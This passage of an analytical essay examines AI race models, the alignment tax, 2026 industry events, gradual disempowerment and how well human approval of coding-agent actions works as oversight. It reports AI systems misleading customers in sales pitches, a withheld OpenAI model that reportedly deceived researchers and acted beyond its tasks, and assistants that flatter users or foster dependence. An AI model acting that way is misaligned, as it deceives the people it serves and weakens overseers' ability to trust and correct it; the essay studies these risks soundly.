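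Competition still helped to cause both failures, which gives the critics some support. A seller who trains a model on whatever customers prefer is rewarding it for ignoring the instruction to be truthful, and a seller who stops may lose customers to one who doesn't. Critch expected companies to pay for obedient AI because their customers would insist on it. But in a test, real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original model's in 56 per cent of 925 comparisons, so customers may not notice when a model ignores that instruction.

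It is less clear that deception won the sales. Llama's success rate rose by 5.9 points, while the share of its pitches that misled customers rose by only 0.3 points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had won a sale that would otherwise have been lost, those pitches would explain only about a twentieth of the gain. Unless GPT-4o missed much of the deception, most of the improvement came from pitches that were more persuasive without being false. A developer who removed the misleading pitches from the training data might therefore keep nearly all of the extra sales.

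## Do better alignment methods make a race safer?

If a seller can stop misleading customers and keep nearly all the extra sales, honesty costs the seller little. Byrnes argued that a low alignment tax like this helps at any takeoff speed. But developers who are racing each other can use a method with a lower tax to go faster, which might leave people no safer than before.

### Giving up safety for speed

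*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race to create the first powerful AI. It assumes that this AI would transform the world, so finishing second is worth little. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the safety levels the other teams chose.

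A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, *e* and *µ* are both 1, and neither team knows how capable anyone is. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. If one lowers its safety to 0.8, it wins 68 per cent of the time and its expected payoff rises to 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, so they keep undercutting each other until both reach a safety level of 0.5. At that point, cutting safety by another 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by about one percentage point, which adds 0.005 to its expected payoff. It would also make the AI 0.01 less safe in the half of cases where the team wins, which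 lowers its expected payoff by the same amount, so neither team gains by changing its safety level. The chance of disaster is now 50 per cent, and each team expects a payoff of 0.25, half of what it would expect if both chose complete safety.

With *n* teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, the level at which they stop is

*s* = *µ* / (*en*),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. The table shows the chance of disaster in the two-team case and what happens if one number changes.

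| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Enmity of 0.5 instead of 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| *µ* of 2 instead of 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. A team with a one in five chance of winning loses less by skimping on safety, because its AI probably won't be the one that gets built. The exception is a race in which teams know only their own capability and *µ* is high. Only weak teams skimp on safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. More enmity between teams never reduces the risk.

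More surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. But this result depends on the details of the model. *Information in risky technology races* summarises a later model, which suggests that public knowledge of capabilities helps in the early, uncertain stages of development, because rivals who learn that they are far apart may compete less. It also warns against relying too heavily on any one model of a race, including the one it summarises.

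The important number for the alignment tax is *µ*. When it is high, teams differ so much in capability that skimping on safety gains them little. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) interprets *µ* as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it safe. A method that halves the speed a team must give up for complete safety therefore has the same effect as doubling *µ*. In the two-team case, it cuts the risk from 50 per cent to zero if the teams are ignorant, and from 67 per cent to 33 or 42 per cent if they are not.

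Armstrong and colleagues found that a higher *µ* reduced the risk in every case, which supports Byrnes. But in their model, a team's capability is fixed, so the team can speed up only by dropping precautions. It cannot use a better safety method to attempt a more ambitious AI.

### When a safer technology invites bigger risks

Suppose a company can release a modest AI with a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster or a powerful one with a 20 per cent chance, and chooses the modest one. Researchers then find an alignment method that halves both risks. If the company sticks to the modest AI, the risk falls to 1 per cent. But if it decides 10 per cent is low enough to release the powerful one, the risk rises from 2 per cent to 10. Economists call this change in behaviour risk compensation, as when a driver goes faster because the car has better brakes. A more reckless company that had already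 chosen the powerful AI would see its risk fall from 20 per cent to 10.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied this effect in a race between two states to deploy a dangerous technology. Each state's knowledge rises by chance from level 1 to level 3, where the technology is perfectly safe. Before that, a state can wait or use the most powerful version it can build. A state at level 2 can also use a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster reduces each state's utility by 1, while losing the race reduces the loser's utility by *e*, which is less than 1. Each state would therefore rather lose than cause a disaster, but it may still risk one, partly because it fears that the other will.

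In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, enmity is 0.3, the leader is at level 2 and the laggard is at level 1. The weaker version has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time a state at level 2 uses it. They assumed the safest pattern of behaviour where the states could settle into more than one. The last column below follows from their figures.

| Risk each time a state uses its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
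|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait. If the laggard catches up, both use the weaker version. | 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses the weaker version and the laggard waits. If the laggard catches up, both use the most powerful version. | 9% |
| 16% | Both use their most powerful version immediately. | 17% |
| 6% | Both use their most powerful version immediately. | 6% |

Making the technology safer at first makes the race more dangerous. When the risk of the most powerful version falls from 22 per cent to 16 per cent, the states stop holding back, and the overall chance of disaster quadruples. Further improvements then lower that chance, because the states can't respond by becoming more reckless. But even when the risk of the most powerful version has fallen to 6 per cent, the overall chance of disaster is still higher than it was at 22 per cent.

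A safety improvement can raise the total risk if rivals are avoiding their most dangerous technology and the improvement is just large enough to persuade them to use it. If they would use that technology anyway, the improvement reliably lowers the risk. Bitter enemies are more likely than moderate rivals to use the technology anyway, so a safety improvement is more likely to help when enmity is high. Reducing enmity never increases the danger in this model, but it does lead rivals to hold back more, and a safety improvement can undo that restraint.

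Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back a partial safety advance until it can cut the risk substantially, or work on making a less powerful version of the technology safer so that states prefer it. Both suggestions are awkward for alignment researchers. Under the first, a company that keeps its methods secret until they are nearly perfect also withholds them from rivals who are already taking the risk.

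A developer that is behind may gamble on cruder technology if enmity is high and the technology has a decent chance of winning. It would be more careful if it caught up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar tendency among human players who had to choose between safe and unsafe development. In such a race, a safety method that only the leader has does not reduce the risk from the developer that is behind.

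### How much of the gain survives

An increase in risk may be rare. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model by Trager, Stafford, Dafoe and others. In that model, a safety breakthrough can leave companies' AI systems just as risky as before, because each company uses the improvement to increase performance. Risk can also rise, but only if the breakthrough works equally well at all performance levels and the winner depends on performance in one particular way. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice.

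In the same model, cheaper safety helps when companies have already pushed performance so far that any further increase would be prohibitively expensive, because they can then use a safety improvement only to become safer. Small improvements are therefore most useful when companies care little about safety, and may be wasted on companies that are already somewhat careful. Only a large improvement is sure to help in both cases.

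In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) modelled three companies racing from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main example, they devote half their computing power to making AI more capable, finish in 18 months and have a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. These figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and from Gan's own assumptions, so they illustrate how the model works and do not estimate the real danger.

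If safety research became 25 per cent more productive and the companies went no faster, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 per cent to 63. But the companies would raise the share of computing power they spend on capability from 50 per cent to 61, so the chance would fall only to 66. Across the improvements Gan tested, the faster race cancelled 26 to 34 per cent of the gain, so better safety research was still well worth having.

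A rule that limited all three companies' capability research would do much more in this example. Under the rule that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6 per cent. If one company followed the rule alone, its rivals would slow down only a little, and the chance would still be 57 per cent. Gan found that with a lower starting risk of 25 per cent, a common rule would cut the chance to about 4 per cent.

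| Change from the 75 per cent starting point | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive | 66% |
| Every company spends five times as much of its computing power on safety | 54% |
| One company alone slows down to the pace of the common rule | 57% |
| All three companies follow the common rule | 6% |

Gan did not estimate how hard each change would be to achieve, so the comparison does not show that the next researcher should work on agreements. Soares, who doubted that leading developers would form an alliance, could accept every figure in the table and still choose alignment. The rule also depends on alignment research. If the companies learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only expose people to dangerous AI for longer, and there would be no reason for even a common rule to slow them.

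The models support a qualified version of Byrnes's claim. A low tax helps most when developers will build dangerous systems however high the tax is, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model it helps even if the winner takes everything. It helps less, and occasionally does harm, when developers are holding back from building something more powerful because they fear an accident. None of this depends directly on takeoff speed, so the claim can fail in a slow takeoff as well as a fast one.

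### Did developers pay the tax in 2026?

OpenAI had been releasing models quickly when it decided to hold one back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before. It planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, the new model reportedly disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

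This looks like a company accepting part of the alignment tax. It gave up a better product because that product was badly aligned, while several competitors were trying to overtake it. OpenAI also wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

Holding back the product seems to have hurt OpenAI only modestly, though. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in the newsletter *AI #195*. Customers might not have wanted an agent that lied and ignored instructions anyway, which fits Critch's view that companies will pay for obedient AI out of self-interest. And a company can hold back a product without slowing the research that leads to the next one. We can't tell from this case what OpenAI would do if caution set it back a year, or if a model passed every test and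 its makers still had doubts.

The decision also matters for the race models because it suggests that OpenAI was not pushing performance as far as it could. It had a more capable model and chose not to sell it. According to Modeling Cooperation, a developer that is holding back in this way may use a small safety improvement to increase performance. If researchers had found a cheap way to stop most of the deception in September, OpenAI might have released a more independent AI in October. People would have been safer only if that model, with its remaining faults, was less dangerous than the one already on sale.

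The following day, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. As Gan points out, it also doesn't cover how fast the companies may develop AI, so each still gains as much as before by speeding up. The accord might lead them to work harder on safety, which in Gan's example would reduce the danger without ending the race.

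### Limits that every company shares

By November, people at OpenAI were proposing limits on capability itself. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported a proposal from Jakub Pachocki to use perplexity as a common measure. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*th word of a text with *N* words, its perplexity is

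exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If that probability rises to one in five, the perplexity falls to 5. A perplexity limit would forbid companies to go below some figure until they had shown that their safeguards worked.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called on AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that companies would have to put safeguards in place before each step up. Altman and Brockman thought such limits would be needed even if alignment succeeded, because a perfectly aligned AI might still be beyond human control if it was far beyond human understanding, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence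 to Keep Humans in Control*. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future.

The proposal would bind every company, which is the feature that matters most in Gan's model. It also addresses risk compensation directly. When safety methods improve, companies normally decide for themselves how much of the added safety to trade for capability, but under a shared limit they would have to decide together.

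Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. A company at the limit could use this training to make its model much better at hacking or running a business without changing its score for predicting text, so the race would continue in a part of development that nobody was measuring.

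This objection is serious, but it applies to the measure, not to the idea of a shared limit. Companies could combine several measures, or limit computing power instead, as in Gan's model. Each choice leaves something out, and a company that is behind will prefer a measure on which its rivals have to stop first. A competitor answered within days and published its own figures, which is encouraging. But companies give up very little by publishing proposals and figures, so these are much weaker evidence of restraint than a cancelled release.

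Competition law may hinder companies that want to slow down together. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies hold safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

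The subscribers' complaint has some merit, because competitors who agree to hold back a better product can harm their customers, and companies could use safety as an excuse to do it. Gan distinguishes agreements about the pace of research and safety standards from agreements about prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption from antitrust law would be harmless. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. A government could avoid much of this problem by setting the limit itself.

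The lawsuit did not stop Altman and Brockman from making their proposal ten weeks later, but the legal risk could still deter companies from signing anything definite. A company that fears having to pay damages for restraint faces a higher alignment tax, and better alignment methods would not reduce that increase.

### How much time a fast takeoff leaves

Gan's example shows why companies could easily wait too long to make an agreement. The takeoff lasts 18 months if they race, but progress speeds up, so the first half of the distance takes about 15 months and the second half only three. About three quarters of the danger falls in those last three months. Companies that waited for alarming evidence at the halfway point would have only a few weeks to agree on a measure, a limit and a way to catch cheating.

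The events of 2026 give a rough idea of how long that takes. When Kaplan replied, a little over two months after the White House accord, two leading companies still disagreed about what to measure, even though both were willing to discuss limits in public and did not have to bring in China. If those talks had begun at Gan's halfway point, they would have used more than two thirds of the remaining time.

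Delay may also reduce risk less if takeoff is very short. Gan compared an 18-month takeoff with a nine-month one that carries the same total danger. When companies race at the usual pace, slowing down slightly gives them more time for safety research, which helps about equally in both cases. But the nine-month takeoff concentrates the danger in half the time, so each extra month with dangerous AI does more harm. One more month of delay therefore removes a little over half as much risk as in the 18-month takeoff.

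If takeoff lasts only weeks, companies will have no time to negotiate and will have to rely on the agreements and alignment methods they already have. Byrnes's advice to start early therefore applies to the measure and the legal questions too.

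## Does human oversight erode even when each system is aligned?

A company in a race can save time by cutting its safety research or by consulting people less often. To keep up with rivals, the boards in Critch's scenario stop meeting with their automated chief executives. Those meetings had kept each AI closer to what its board wanted. No director is foolish to stop them, given what the rivals are doing, and each AI follows its instructions. But if this goes on long enough, no board is really in charge of its company.

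### Was the chief executive ever aligned?

Christiano thought Critch had described a misaligned AI. He called it "a paradigm example of being misaligned" when an AI keeps its board happy from one decision to the next while drifting away from what the board really wants. He also considered an AI misaligned if people had to check on it every day to stop it from taking their property and refusing to return it. On this view, an aligned chief executive would stay loyal without the board meetings, so the board needs better single-system alignment.

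Critch was using the word differently. He treated alignment as a matter of degree, because he expected researchers to keep improving it without ever making it perfect. He also thought it dangerous to round a number very close to 1 up to exactly 1. One to the millionth power is still one, but

0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ 4 × 10^−44,

which is zero for any practical purpose. Christiano was happy to talk about degrees, but he thought the AIs in the Production Web fell a long way short.

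A commenter suggested that the disagreement might depend on how much work a check takes. An AI is only slightly misaligned if a few people can correct it in a couple of days, and badly misaligned if correcting it takes a large share of the effort that went into training it. The commenter guessed that Christiano expected checks to become much harder as AIs grew more capable, while Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but become too slow for a company that has to keep up. The boards mainly need alignment research if Christiano is right, and an agreement to keep holding the meetings if Critch is right.

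### How small shortfalls add up

Critch's calculation treats 0.9999 as the chance that a single decision does no lasting harm. It also assumes that the million decisions are independent and that nobody corrects a mistake.

If the decisions are not independent, the result can be very different. Suppose one AI in 10,000 has a hidden fault that eventually ruins everything, and the others never go wrong. The chance of a good outcome is then about 99.99 per cent, however many decisions the AI makes.

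Correcting harmful decisions matters just as much. The table is based on Critch's figure and his assumption of independence, but in it people catch and reverse some of the harmful decisions in time.

| Harmful decisions that people reverse | Chance that a million decisions do no lasting harm |
|---|---|
| None | Practically zero |
| 90% | 0.005% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% |

The AI is equally well aligned in every row, so the calculation shows how much a board may give up by cancelling the meetings, not that an imperfect AI must lead to disaster.

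A company can also drift without making any single harmful decision. A million small errors in random directions mostly cancel out and leave it about a thousand steps from where it started, while a million in the same direction leave it a million steps away. Competition tends to push errors in the same direction, because being slower than its rivals usually loses a company more business than being less careful.

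### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the same kind of handover across a whole society. It argues that economies, governments and cultures give people much of what they want for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people's work and cooperation, so they can't neglect people's needs completely. This dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, but it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

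For more than a century, about 60 per cent of US GDP has gone to labour. Wages give people money to spend, which gives companies a reason to make what people want. If AI does most of the work, people lose much of this influence unless they get money in some other way. Rising wages would not prove that people were safe, because in a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task. Expecting automation can also speed it up, because employers and workers have less reason to invest in skills that AI may soon replace.

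Governments depend on people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers, police and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which can more easily ignore its citizens. If taxes on people's work supply 80 per cent of a government's revenue, a general strike that stops all work for a month costs it about a fifteenth of that year's total. If those taxes supply only 5 per cent, the same strike costs it less than half a per cent. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. An automated army perfectly aligned with the government would not refuse, so in this case better single-system alignment could leave citizens with less protection.

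The argument about culture is more speculative. In the past, an idea that ruined the people who believed it tended to die out with them, but AIs could keep spreading such an idea whatever it did to people. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example that is mostly harmless. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes turned into a moody character called Sydney. What users and journalists wrote about Sydney became training data, and other companies' models can now easily slip into the same character.

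People might try to use one institution to repair another. If wages disappear, a government can tax AI profits and pay everybody an income. But citizens then get their income from a government that no longer depends on them.

Kulveit and colleagues write that society can drift away from people's interests "while each individual AI system successfully follows the local specification of its goals". Following a specification is a weaker condition than alignment as Christiano understands it, since he calls the board's AI misaligned even though it follows its instructions. So some replies to the paper reject its conclusion partly because they assume better-aligned AIs than the paper does.

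### Would anybody let it happen?

In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that people would lose control in this way if they could align each AI with its principal at little extra cost. He expected powerful people to ask their AIs how a new way of running a company or country would affect their own power, and to choose something else if they would lose it. They would do this out of self-interest, without needing an agreement with their rivals.

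Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, reached a similar conclusion in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argued that even if nobody earns wages, people will still own the machines and receive the income from them. As long as people have most of the money, they can also influence culture through what they choose to watch and read. The few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies could have truthful assistants that warn them of a catastrophe, much as Shulman expected aligned advisers to warn governments. Davidson thought a few people might well end up with nearly all the power, but he guessed that everyone losing power despite solving alignment was about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

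These replies are reasons to doubt that *nobody* will be in charge, but they offer little comfort to most people. A citizen with no wages, no shares and no influence over the government has lost control even if every AI faithfully serves its owner. Greenblatt did not think his argument should reassure a typical person.

Davidson also questioned whether handing over decisions is bad. People are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might give them more of what they want than they could get by deciding for themselves. This is a fair challenge to anyone who measures control by counting the decisions people make. But people still need a way to check whether the AI is as well aligned as they think.

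One of the paper's authors accepted that an AI truly aligned with somebody would try to help that person avoid such a trap. The author thought the result would depend on how hard it is to coordinate. People might "walk into a trap with eyes wide open" if coordination is very hard, but they might be fine if it is easy.

Another participant imagined two teams of people and AIs competing for power. One team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible, and the other adds that its people must stay in charge. The participant expected the first team to win and its people to lose control. Greenblatt replied that the second team's AI could pursue power just as hard and still leave people to decide how to use the results. He put the present cost of feeding everyone at only about 1 per cent of the world's output. He thought caution would set the second team back once, while he took his opponent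 to believe that it would keep setting the team back. As with the alignment tax, repeated setbacks do far more damage. Each day-long meeting would slow the team again, so Greenblatt's argument works best if the AI stays loyal without many meetings.

Kulveit's own objection was about whom the AI would serve. In his view, chief executives and prime ministers often serve the institutions they lead more than they direct them, and AI is mostly built and deployed by institutions, not individuals. He imagined someone asking an AI how to avoid losing control. The AI replies that the government needs massive reform, but that it can't advise on destabilising the government because its overseers would object. It offers mental health advice instead. Such an AI may be well aligned with the government that supervises it without being much help to the person who asked.

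Steven Byrnes saw a problem even if everyone had a loyal AI. Under what he called a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", an AI that satisfies people's preferences does not supply wisdom they lack. If someone would rather not question a cherished belief or make a fuss, an AI can respect that wish, and so count as aligned, while the person heads for disaster. Developers could train the AI to give more weight to the person's long-term interests, but they would then be deciding which of the person's wishes mattered most. Byrnes also set out the optimistic case and did not choose between the two, but he thought coordination would often need nearly everyone to be sensible. For example, a race would continue if half of all decision-makers let their AIs negotiate an end to it and the other half refused.

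A reply to *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* suggested corrigibility as a remedy. A corrigible AI is, roughly, one that lets people correct it and helps them do so. Corrigibility would deal with an AI that won't return property on request, but it would not help a board that no longer wanted to look for mistakes.

Davidson tried to build the strongest version of the scenario and found it more convincing than he had expected. In it, about twenty leading AI companies compete for customers, and several groups of countries develop their own AI. The AIs are somewhat misaligned but do not seek power. People come to prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks, and companies sell them what they want. Those who insist on the truth become a shrinking minority. He still doubted that AIs would stay only somewhat misaligned for long, because people would set millions of AIs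 to work on alignment. He expected those AIs to be either good enough to finish the job or so badly misaligned that the danger would be a more familiar one.

Another objection, from Jedlička (2026) in *Why do we need social singularity?*, is that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that might stop it. People notice what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. They may do so early, because they react to what they expect AI to do as well as to what it has done. This is a good reason not to treat the decline as inevitable. But a strike works only if somebody needs the strikers, and AI may remove that need, so resistance is more likely to succeed if it comes early.

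### What people do when an AI asks for permission

Some of the best evidence about oversight comes from programming, because companies that make coding agents can record how often users approve an agent's actions. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports the results of Anthropic's study of how people used the agent, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent do everything without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent.

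However, experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Many seem to have stopped approving every step and started watching for trouble instead. Anthropic also notes that some users may just have been changing a default setting to suit their preferences.

Approving every step turned out to be a poor safeguard anyway. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. Anthropic also arranged an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. In each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request. The table compares the testers with auto mode, an automated check that reviews each action and blocks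 risky ones.

| Who checked the commands | Dangerous commands caught |
|---|---|
| Testers | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) |
| Auto mode | 937 of 1,053 (89%) |
| Both together | 943 of 1,053 (89.6%) |

The testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had already described this problem as "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report the same tendency at Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool. Critch's board cancels its meetings openly, but a tired user can keep approving requests long after they have mostly stopped checking them.

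In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default. Users at business customers that adopted it submitted about 25 per cent more code changes. This gives more cautious companies a reason to follow, as the boards do in Critch's example. On these figures, people who switch to auto mode lose very little oversight and gain a much better check. However, they then depend on a check from the same company that makes the agent, and a fault common to the agent and the check could go unnoticed.

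Anthropic used these results to justify a change to its own product. The testers worked in a special environment, so they had no files of their own to lose and may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment's results, although users had chosen their own settings and may have done different kinds of work in each mode.

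People seem to pay more attention when the agent asks about something larger. Users rejected 39 per cent of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3 per cent of its individual requests. They might reject a plan because it is inconvenient rather than dangerous, but they are at least making a choice. This fits the argument in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can choose how independently an agent works, whatever its abilities. If so, developers could slow the loss of oversight by having agents ask people fewer, better questions.

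### When people hand over their judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied whether people hand over personal judgements and decisions to AI. They used AI models to screen 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025 for cases where the AI could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over decisions that depend on their values. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner and seemed to send the AI's words unchanged.

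Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might badly distort a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 cases a day. Moderate or severe cases appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those on health, and less than 1 per cent of those on software.

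These figures mostly measure the potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues found far fewer conversations with signs that a user had acted on a distorted belief (about 0.048 per cent) or regretted an action (about 0.018 per cent). The true rates may be higher, because someone who regrets sending a message may never tell the chatbot.

Moderate and severe cases also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations that users had chosen to rate. Sharma and colleagues could not explain the increase, which may reflect a change in who leaves ratings. Users gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average, which casts doubt on the hope that people will demand truthful advisers and fits Davidson's strongest version of the scenario. A company that trains its AI on such ratings could teach it to encourage dependence even if no one at the company wants that.

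It is harder to say whether these AIs were misaligned. An AI that confirms a user's delusion fails that user on almost any view. But an AI that writes a difficult message on request is doing what the user asked, and only the user can say whether it should have asked a few questions first.

Neither set of measurements shows that people are losing control of society. Both cover one company's products, and Sharma and colleagues looked at single conversations, not at what happened to people over the following years. The four researchers, two of whom also helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest that people working with AI may outcompete people working alone, and that important work could then reflect human values less and less. Their data cannot be used to test this. Researchers can't tell whether a government still needs its citizens from how carefully the country's programmers check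 AI's work. They would need figures such as AI's share of GDP and the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, which Kulveit and colleagues want somebody to collect.

### More time to drift and more time to notice

A slow takeoff gives people more time to hand over decisions. If they give AI a tenth of their remaining decisions each year, they keep 90 per cent after one year, 35 per cent after ten and 12 per cent after twenty. If AI instead goes far beyond human ability within a few months, a sudden takeover may come before people have handed over many decisions. One of the paper's authors agreed that faster progress would be a good objection to the scenario.

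The slow version also gives people more chances to change course. Davidson therefore suggested leaving much of the work until the problem appears, when people will understand it better and have more capable AI to help. This is sensible if people notice the problem while they still have influence. But Claude Code's testers became less watchful as harmless requests piled up, and a society might do the same after many years of handing over decisions with good results. Laws that require people to keep some powers, such as the right to dismiss an automated chief executive, may also be easier to pass while governments still depend on voters' work and taxes.

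In a fast takeoff, the checks become too slow. Suppose a board meets its automated chief executive once a month. At each meeting, the directors have a month of decisions to review if the AI works at a human pace, but more than eight years' worth if it works a hundred times faster. Meeting more often would help only until the AI could do serious damage in less time than the directors need to read a report. After that, boards would need an AI that stayed loyal between meetings, not just an agreement with each other to keep meeting.
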